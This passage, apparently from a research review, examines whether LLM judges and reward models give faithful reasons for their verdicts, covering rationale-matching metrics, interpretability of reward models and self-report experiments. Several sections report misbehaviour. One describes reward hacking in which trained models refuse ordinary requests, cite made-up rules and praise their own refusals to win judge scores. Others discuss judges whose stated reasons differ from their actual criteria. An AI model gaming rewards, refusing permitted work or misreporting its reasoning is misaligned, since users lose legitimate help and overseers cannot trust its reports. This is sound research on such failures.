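| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 |

A human expert would also score below 1. In one printed example, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The merged list has three points against the worse answer: it makes an unsupported claim that Geoffrey Howe felt "mesmerized", it doesn't deny the hypnosis, and it digresses about metaphors. The third expert's comment makes only the first point, so it would score 0.33, about the same as GPT-5's average, even though the list includes that expert's own reason. Scoring each expert against the others would show how much of the models' shortfall is ordinary disagreement between people.

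### Training a judge to give the experts' reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models with two different rewards. One depended only on whether the verdict was right, and the other multiplied that by a score for matching the experts' reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. Verdict-only training also made the reasons vaguer. The share that cited specific evidence fell from 93.6% to 45.4%, as remarks such as "the code has a logical error" replaced specific evidence.

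They call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later, which this measure does not detect.

When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted what it had just written. Verdicts still contradicted reasons in 16.5% of cases when the two rewards were added, compared with 0.9% when they were multiplied. A judge can therefore learn to write the experts' reasons without basing its verdicts on them. Multiplying the rewards removes most of the visible contradictions, but a judge that wrote the experts' reasons and decided on other grounds would earn the same reward if its verdicts usually matched theirs.

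### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measure a similar mismatch, which they call spurious correctness:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with a misaligned rationale / all right verdicts

In one example, a user froze during a presentation. Answer A is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list, while answer B is clinical. The judge correctly prefers A, but its reason is that the list is easy to scan. The reference reason is A's empathy, so the verdict counts as spuriously correct.

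| Judge | Right verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 62.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rates, but it also wrote the reference reasons and graded every judge against them. It wrote the HelpSteer3 references by merging human experts' comments. PPE-Preference has no such comments, so the researchers told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why that answer was better. When Gemini judged these pairs itself, it chose the labelled winner only 62.7% of the time, so more than a third of its explanations probably justify a choice it wouldn't have made.

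Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's grading with human grading on 53 HelpSteer3 rationales and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This supports using Gemini to grade whether reasons match, but it doesn't test the reference reasons Gemini wrote for PPE-Preference.

### Two judges that decide on the same criterion

Agreeing with the reference reasons is different from being faithful. Two judges might both prefer whichever answer has a bulleted list. The first has learned to write like an expert and gives empathy as its reason for choosing A, while the second gives the list as its reason. Lai and colleagues' test would pass the first judge and fail the second, even though only the second gives the criterion it used.

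Rewriting answer A would show this. Both judges would stop preferring A if it lost its bullets but kept every sympathetic phrase, and both would still choose it if it kept its bullets but became as unsympathetic as B. Because the judges give the same verdict every time, a model trained on either one would learn to write lists.

None of the measures in this section can replace such a test. They show whether a judge's reasons are good, match reference reasons, stay stable between runs or are consistent with the verdict. A judge can score well on all four even if it decided on other grounds, and it can score badly because it accurately reports a poor criterion.

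### Whether good reasons predict good training

A judge's reasons could still be a useful sign of its criteria. Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model. The two were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's spurious correctness was much higher. The researchers used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

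They then correlated reward models' fidelity scores on each benchmark with the average performance of the models trained on them. The fidelity score, used here instead of spurious correctness, is the share of all decisions with both the right verdict and an aligned rationale. For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 0.747 × (1 − 0.590) = 0.306. Across the three benchmarks, the fidelity score's correlation with trained-model performance was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

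This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published correlations cover only seven reward models, and RRM-32B combines ordinary accuracy with a very poor training result. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published averages are 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but by much less, and six models are too few to be confident about the gap. In one comparison, the judge with more spurious correctness also produced a slightly better model. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, but the model trained with this judge averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the original judge.

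R-Align is also the name of Lai and colleagues' training method, which rewards a judge only if its verdict is right and its rationale matches the reference. It reduced Qwen3-14B's spurious correctness to 29.2%, and the model trained on the resulting judge averaged 61.7. The trained model's improvement is better evidence about the judge's criteria than the lower rate is, because the trained model never learns from the rationale. Its reward is +1 if the judge prefers its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. Better rationales alone would not have improved the trained model, so the judge's verdicts must have changed too, though this doesn't show that they now follow from the stated reasons.

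### Checking a rationale without a reference

A valid reason gets no credit in these tests if the reference doesn't include it. DeCert, the method proposed in *Judging the Justification*, avoids this by scoring a rationale on three other properties:

- Soundness: its claims are true of the answers, and its conclusions follow from them.
- Coverage: it addresses the important differences between the answers, which a language model lists without seeing the rationale.
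- Decision support: its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict under preset criterion weights.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores on two can't offset a very low score on the third.

Decision support counts every criterion the rationale leaves open against the preferred answer. For code, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale establishes only that answer A is more correct. The other criteria then count for B, so A's margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the score, (1 + margin) / 2, is 0.40. If the rationale also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the margin rises to 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the score to 0.65. The weights come from the evaluation policy, not the judge, so a judge that decided on clarity alone could still get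 a high score by writing about correctness.

In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while answer B converts the units wrongly and gives about five minutes. Two rationales favoured A. One identified the conversion error and scored 0.98. The other described B's five minutes as "factually correct", favoured A largely for its presentation, and scored 0.49. Both had perfect scores for decision support, so the difference came from soundness and coverage.

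DeCert uses these scores to build training pairs, including pairs in which both judgements reach the right verdict but one has a better rationale. The researchers compared it with training on the same data using verdicts alone:

| Base model | RM-Bench, verdicts alone | RM-Bench, DeCert | JudgeBench, verdicts alone | JudgeBench, DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
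| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The JudgeBench figures count a verdict as correct only if the judge gives it with the answers in both orders. By the same measure, HelpSteer3 scores rose by 14.8 points for Llama and 9.3 points for Qwen over the untrained models. The method also improved a measure based on the human points that Wang and colleagues extracted, from 0.21 to 0.26, although it hadn't used those points in training.

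The coverage check is probably the weakest part. GPT-4o-mini, which lists the important differences, found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had noted. GPT-4o found 30%, so switching to it would barely help. A rationale can therefore get full marks for coverage while missing most of what people thought important.

The researchers also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, and checked whether the rationale changed with it. DeCert raised the share of updated assessments from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama, and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. This is closer to a test of faithfulness because it shows whether the rationale responds to the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the verdict responds for the same reason. The polished judge could pass by noticing that A had become less sympathetic, and still choose A because of its bullet points. *Judging the Justification*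 acknowledges that its analyses don't establish whether the rationales reflect how the model decides.

### Reasons that change between runs

If a judge gives the same verdict every time but a different reason each time, none of those reasons alone can fully explain the verdict. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) looked for this pattern using 320 synthetic performance reviews and career statements. Four judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, answered yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it had at most 200 words. Each judge ran 90 times on each text at temperature 0. Software then extracted the main number, quotation or assertion from each justification and grouped the matches. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group.

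Verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, but the stability of the reasons depended on the question:

| Question | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the review use the required phrase for growth areas? | 99% |
| Does the career statement name at least two listed skills? | 92% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Is the career vision action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |

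For the word limit, the most common count appeared in only about 17 of the 90 runs. If a judge reports 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, at least one count is wrong. Shergadwala suggests that the judges invented figures to support a verdict they had already reached. That is possible, but the output format put the justification before the answer. A rough estimate is also enough when a text is clearly under the limit, so "It is under 200 words" could be the real reason even if the exact count is made up.

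Low stability is even harder to interpret for questions of style. A judge that cites "transform" on one run and "lead" on another may be applying the same criterion but choosing different examples. The grouping was also strict, so a paraphrase could count as a new reason. Stable reasons can also be false, as they would be if the polished judge praised A's empathy in all 90 runs but empathy didn't affect its verdict.

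### Reasoning judges as training signals

A judge that reasons at length before scoring might be harder to fool, since it has more opportunity to apply its stated criteria. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training other models, and the gold-standard judge scored those models' answers.

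Models trained with judges that didn't reason earned higher and higher rewards, usually reaching the maximum of 9, but their gold-standard scores eventually fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. Larger judges delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Models trained with judges that reasoned had gold-standard scores that kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

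The rise came from a strategy of refusing requests, not from better answers. Throughout the 100 outputs the researchers read from a trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused ordinary requests, cited made-up rules that forbade them, and added text declaring its refusal correct. The judges' instructions emphasised following the user's request precisely, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and warned against answers designed to win high scores. Refusing to write about good habits, for example, meets hardly any of these criteria, yet the gold-standard judge rewarded it. Rewriting that judge's instructions to target the strategy didn't help.

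The written reasoning seems to have affected what the smaller judges rewarded. An 8-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning agreed with its scores at 0.893 (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only scores, but used rubrics written by the gold-standard judge, did about as well, at 0.897. Yet models trained with the rubric judge lost gold-standard score in the usual way, as did models trained with reasoning judges that had never seen the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Imitating a reference judge's reasons may therefore pass on its actual criteria, including weaknesses that it never states.

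The refusal strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared the answers, the trained Llama scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below o3 at 92.4%. This could also affect the evidence on rationale training, since some of its largest gains are on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues report 69.1% on creative writing with their combined reward and 62.0% with verdicts alone. Models trained with Lai and colleagues' 14B judges scored 60.2 with R-Align and 55.9 without it, but gained only 1.0 and 2.4 points on two sets of competition maths problems, whose answers can be checked. There is no sign that either group's models used the refusal strategy, but human readers would need to confirm that the larger gains on Arena-Hard-V2 reflect better answers.

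## Measuring criteria inside the reward model

The tests described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the calculation in between. Scalar reward models are convenient for this because they output a single number. An ordinary language model outputs a probability for each of many thousands of possible next words, so researchers first have to choose which of them to explain.

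### Dividing up a score

A language model processes a text in layers. Each layer has two components: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP (a small network that processes each position on its own). Every component adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the total at the last position is the final hidden state h. The reward head is a list of weights w of the same length, and the score is

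r = w · h + b

where w · h multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Since h is a sum of the components' outputs v₁, v₂ and so on, the score is a sum too:

r = w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + b

Each term is one component's direct contribution, and dividing a score up in this way is called attribution. (Most models rescale the final state before the head, so the contributions are exact only once that rescaling is fixed.)

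An intervention changes an activation, lets the rest of the model run, and scores the answer again. A toy model shows how the two methods can disagree. It has three components, A, B and C, which run in order. The head's weights are (2, −1), and b is 0. C adds nothing without A. If B is missing, C compensates by adding (2.5, 1) instead of (1.5, 1).

| Component | Adds | Direct contribution | Score without it | Effect of removing it |
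|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| B | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | (1.5, 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The full score is 4. Attribution credits none of it to A and half of it to B, but removing A halves the score and removing B doesn't change it. Attribution and removal are guaranteed to agree only on C, because no later component can react to C's removal.

### How far the two methods agree

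*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for both kinds of measurement and applies it to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Each model scored about 695 pairs of answers from the test set RewardBench. Attribution placed the last of the 32 MLPs among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

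Interventions took much longer. Testing all 64 components on one pair took about 30 minutes, so 695 pairs would have taken two weeks per model. Nadaf therefore compared the methods on only one pair for each of the three qualities. While the model processed the preferred answer, the library replaced one component's activations with those from the rejected answer and measured the change in score. These are the rank correlations between the size of that change and the size of the attribution:

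| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |

Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1. Nadaf concludes that attribution doesn't predict causal importance, and explains that replacing a late MLP has little effect because parallel paths compensate for it.

That explanation can't apply to the last MLP, because no component comes after it. The last MLP had the largest attribution on Skywork's helpfulness pair (5.60 points), yet replacing the late MLPs had almost no effect. As with component C, replacing the last MLP's output at the last position should change the score by the difference between its direct contributions to the two answers, apart from rescaling. The cause is probably how the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end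 of the shorter text. If the preferred answer is longer, its last position keeps its original activation. The head uses only that position, so replacing the last MLP's output at the other positions doesn't change the score.

The largest effects are also suspect. Replacing the first MLP's output moved the same score by 30.31 points, while the average gap between the two answers in a helpfulness pair was 6.4. Early activations are closely tied to individual words, so this replacement may have produced activations that no real text would produce. The toy model shows that attribution and intervention can differ, but these six correlations are weak evidence of how much they differ in practice. ArmoRM's figures are also approximate because the model combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt, whereas the library uses a plain average of the 19 directions.

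Neither method is enough on its own to identify a criterion. The last MLP contributes heavily to nearly every score, so its place at the top of a list doesn't show whether an answer was preferred for its accuracy or its length.

### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues, whose rewriting tests found preferences about length, hedging and agreement with the user, also tried to remove such preferences from inside the models. For length, they ran each reward model on concise and wordy correct answers to the same maths questions. They averaged the final hidden states of each group and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that should correspond to wordiness. They then removed it from the state of every answer:

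new h = h − (p · h) p

Removing the component of the hidden state h along the unit vector p lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p), where w is the reward head's weight vector. Suppose w · p is 0.5 and a wordy answer lies 4 units further along p than a concise one. The edit then lowers the wordy answer's score by 2 points relative to the concise one's. If w · p were 0, the edit would not change the score, so the edit tests whether the score depends on that direction.

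The edit reduced the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older DeBERTa model. It had the opposite effect on the four newer models, which had penalised wordy correct answers. In Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The researchers also had the five models choose among 64 answers to the same maths question, which is closer to how developers use reward models. In this test, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

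Before the edit for hedging, the models favoured direct answers on all questions. Afterwards, every model favoured direct answers on the questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on the others. A similar edit reduced three models' preference for options in particular list positions. General accuracy on RewardBench 2 averaged 70.1% before the edits and 69.3% with all of them combined.

Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions by editing the reward model without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. They infer that agreement shares a direction with useful signals in the model's final state. They also class the preference for particular language models' styles as resistant to editing, mainly because they argue that style is entangled with content and has several sources. A failed edit doesn't rule out that a reward model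 uses a criterion. The rewriting tests had already shown that a user's wrong suggestion changes the scores, so the failure shows only that removing a single direction can't isolate the cause.

A successful edit can also remove information it was not meant to remove. When the researchers removed directions built from their low, medium and high confidence labels, the correlation between a model's preferred label and its accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The "confidence" directions in Skywork-Llama-8B evidently contained information about correctness as well. Removing them at half strength left that model's correlation at 0.35.

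Nadaf ran a related test that adds directions instead of removing them. In the Skywork model, adding the "confidence" direction raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and adding the "hedging" direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are opposites, so the model is unlikely to reward both in the ordinary sense of the words. The two directions probably share something else, such as a trait of the example answers used to build them. When the library compared confident and hedged versions of the same content, the model gave the confident versions lower scores, but this test used only two pairs.

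The test also adds little to attribution. For all six directions that Nadaf tried in this model, the score rose by 2.8 to 3.0 times the direction's alignment with the head. An addition made close to the head would produce a constant ratio by arithmetic alone.

### Finding features without a list

Researchers have to think of a direction before they can test it, so they can miss criteria they didn't anticipate, as with a preset list of attributes. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without such a list. This network converts an activation into a much longer series of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each number is the strength of one feature. Because few features are active at once, researchers can collect the texts that activate a feature and try to name what those texts have in common.

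Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about 50 million sequences of general text. They then discarded the later layers, froze the part of the autoencoder that produces the features, and trained the earlier layers and a new reward head on preference pairs. The score is

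r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where z is a feature's strength and w its weight in the head. The version made from an 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. Anyone can therefore list every feature's share of a score.

This readable last step didn't reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2. SARM scored 68.4 with a randomly initialised feature layer of the same size in place of the trained one.

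GPT-4o named each feature based on the texts that activated it. "Calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088. To test whether changing these weights could steer the model, Zhang and colleagues took the feature most strongly associated with preferred answers on safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while other scores barely changed.

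Part of this result was guaranteed, because raising a positive weight must raise the score wherever the feature is active. More informatively, the feature was active mainly on good answers to safety questions. But many good answers to harmful requests are refusals, so a feature for refusals would pass the same test. Scoring refusals of harmless requests would help to distinguish a safety feature from a refusal feature.

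Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested features through the training data instead. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' activations. For each feature they added up its activation over all the chosen answers (a) and all the rejected answers (b), and computed

s = (a − b) / (a + b + C)

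where C is the average of a + b across features and stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences for their relevance to safety, and 32 with the top rating remained. The researchers used these to rank the training pairs by how much safer the chosen answer looked. They reversed the labels on the highest-ranked pairs and trained new reward models. For the smaller model, reversing 5% of the labels had these effects on RewardBench scores:

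| How the researchers picked the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, cut the safety score to 83.1 when the pairs were chosen using the features. Discarding the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the score to 94.2, and raised the larger model's score from 94.9 to 96.5.

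The 32 features are good at finding the pairs that teach a safety preference. But Shi and colleagues didn't change the features inside a trained reward model, so these experiments don't establish that its scores depend on them. A useful comparison would be to have GPT-4o rank the pairs for safety directly. If that worked equally well, the features' success would show little about the reward model's own criteria.

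### When a feature's name is wrong

The top-ranked of these features has an s of 0.59. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But by the formula, a positive s means the feature is more active on the chosen answers, which are usually the safer ones. The feature may respond to answers that mention harmful material in order to reject it.

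Some of SARM's feature names are also doubtful. One of the example texts for its "ethical considerations" feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Two of the three example texts for "calculations and programming" end with a boxed final answer, so that feature might respond to a finished solution rather than to calculation.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found evidence of this kind of confusion. They trained an autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 pieces of reasoning with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. They used the rewards only to sort the texts, then looked for features that distinguished the two groups. A selected subset of features separated the groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means tight,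 distinct clusters, and 0 means overlapping ones). This separation alone does not show that the features represent good reasoning.

With all 16,384 features, the silhouette score was only 0.005. The researchers had picked features for how well they separated the groups and then measured the separation on the same texts, which inflates the result. The groups also differed in simpler ways. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section had ended, and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier that used only words and phrases, without activations, reached 0.84.

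Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects completeness, though how much of it completeness explains is uncertain. The 0.70 varied by about 0.20 between splits of the data, and the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 without the words and symbols that mark a final answer, so the groups must differ in other wording too. Still, the controls show that this evidence doesn't justify labeling the features "good reasoning".

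A feature's name is an explanation, so it needs the same kind of test as a judge's rationale. The first step is to edit the text and see whether the feature's strength changes. For the "calculations" feature, a researcher could delete the boxed answer and keep the working, then restore the box and put an error in the working, and compare how each edit affects the feature's strength. The second step is to change the feature and measure the effect on the score. SARM's weight change covers only the second step, so it can show that a feature affects the score even if the feature's name is wrong.

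### Values from the base model

Developers often explain a reward model's criteria by describing its preference data, but the model usually begins as a language model already trained on far more text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this starting point affects the scores in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer. They then compared the rankings using psychologists' lists of words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends").

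Across 27 positive versions of the question, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing ever. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring answers to the positive questions included 5 communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

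These reward models also differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs on another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs or more removed most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 pairs didn't close their gap with either of the others.

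The two starting models also differ in size and vocabulary, so identical training alone doesn't prove that the gap came from the text they had learned from. Stronger evidence comes from the original Llama and Gemma models, before any reward training. The researchers compared the probabilities these models gave to agency and communion words, and found the same pattern both before and after the developers tuned them to follow instructions.

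They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training a model on a reward r raises the probability of answers with a high r, so the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities recovers r, up to a scale and a constant. Very unlikely words can have huge ratios without ever appearing in an answer, so the researchers weighted each word by its average probability under the two models:

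score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 scores 0.48, while one with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹ scores almost nothing, although its ratio is 200 times as large. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

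Single words are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little effect on how a reward model scores a page of medical advice. But two developers could train different base models on the same preference data, describe that data in the same truthful way, and end up with reward models that favour different values. Checking for this requires training at least two base models on the data and comparing their scores, because the description of the data would be the same for both.

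## Training experiments in which the criteria are known

Researchers usually have to estimate the criteria a model uses before they can check its stated reasons against them. They can avoid much of this work by training a model to use criteria they chose, because they then know what an accurate report would contain. They still have to check that the training worked, since the model may learn the new criteria imperfectly or keep some of its old ones.

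### Random preferences for condos and refrigerators

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 decision-makers with names such as Macbeth and Thor. Each faced one type of choice, so Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on the same five attributes every time, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. A decision-maker picks whichever option has the higher

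score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where a is an attribute's value on a common scale and w is its weight. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 48 − 20 = 28, and one with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 4 = 26, so he takes the first.

The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. This data didn't include the weights, so the models could learn them only from the choices. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and fitted a logistic regression to the new choices. The regression estimates the weights in use, meaning how much each attribute affects the odds of choosing an option.

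Finally, the researchers asked each model to imagine making another of Macbeth's choices and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model never stated a choice in the same conversation, so it couldn't infer the weights from its own answer. The researchers averaged ten such reports for each decision-maker.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
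| Weights in use and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in use and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the trained models' reports. The untrained models got the same questions, and their reports had almost no relation to the weights in use. This comparison matters because fine-tuning might have left some of a model's original preferences in place, such as a preference for large condos, and the model could then guess part of its weights from what people usually want.

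### What a correlation of 0.54 means

Squaring the correlation between the reports and the weights gives the share of variance in the weights that the reports account for, assuming a straight-line relationship. This share is 29% for GPT-4o (0.54²) and 25% for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports leave more than two thirds of the variance unexplained for both models.

Some of this shortfall arises because estimating the weights from 50 choices introduces noise, which lowers any correlation with them. GPT-4o's estimated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the targets. Even if noise were the only reason that this correlation was below 1, the noise-free correlation between its reports and its weights would be 0.54 / 0.84 = 0.64, which would still leave about 59% of the variance unexplained.

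The correlation also doesn't show how precise the reports are. With weights spread evenly between −100 and +100, reports that gave every preference the same size would have a correlation of 0.87 if every direction were right, and 0.54 if 81% were right. GPT-4o's reports may well have contained information about size too, but showing that would require a separate correlation for the sizes alone.

### Training a model to report better

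In a second round, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of correct reports for 50 of the decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to about 0.75, or 55% of the variance. The highest figure the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

A third experiment used 100 decision-makers who hadn't appeared in the training, so the models had to rely on what they already assumed about them, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reporting raised the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

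This result is more relevant to judges, whose criteria usually aren't random numbers installed by researchers. It is also less well controlled, because a model could report its weights accurately by using common sense. If it assumes that most people want natural light, it will probably choose brighter condos for an unfamiliar character and also report a high weight for light, without any special access to its own decisions. The training may have improved the reports partly by teaching the models how to answer, for example by using more of the scale. A useful control would be to check whether GPT-4o's reports predict GPT-4o-mini's weights as well as they predict GPT-4o's.

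In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call the random-weight study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. In their own experiments with another type of test, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activations. A simple classifier given only the input did about as well as the models. A model could therefore do well on that test by using the input alone, a shortcut that random weights rule out.

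But Singh and colleagues note that the models may be retrieving a stored fact about themselves. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could make a model more likely both to choose condos with low ceilings and to describe Macbeth as someone who dislikes high ones. The description would be accurate even if the model produced it without drawing on the process that makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this possibility open.

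A stored fact about a judge's criteria could be good enough for auditing the judge if it stayed accurate. It would become a problem if later training changed the criteria but not the judge's description of them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studies this question of changing behaviour and fixed training examples, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned. Both extend the idea without repeating the original experiment. Singh and colleagues discuss replications of a different self-report test but cite none of this one.

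### From condos to verdicts

Judging differs in two important ways from the task Plunkett and colleagues tested. The models were given five labelled values for each condo, but a judge has to work out from the text how accurate or clear an answer is. The models also reported a general rule for a whole type of choice, while a rationale is supposed to explain one verdict.

A rationale can cite a criterion that the reward model does use and still give the wrong reason for a particular verdict. In the earlier toy reward model, accuracy was a real criterion, but the longer answer won despite being less accurate. A test of rationales therefore has to identify what decided each case. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) does this by using logistic regression to find the attribute that most strongly supports each choice.

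Judges have at least some stable criteria that they could report. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated how much weight each judge gives to separate attributes by fitting its overall verdicts to its judgements of those attributes. Weights from two halves of the same judge's data agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, while weights from different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Researchers could therefore ask each judge for its weights and check whether the report fits that judge better than it fits the others, which a generic account of what judges value would not do.

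In a stronger version of the experiment, researchers would train a judge to score answers using weights they had chosen, then rewrite the answers and see whether its scores changed as those weights predict. They would then collect both the judge's reported weights and its ordinary rationales. If the reported weights were accurate but the rationales weren't, the judge would be able to report its criteria but wouldn't normally do so.

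### How a reward can teach a model to hide its reasons

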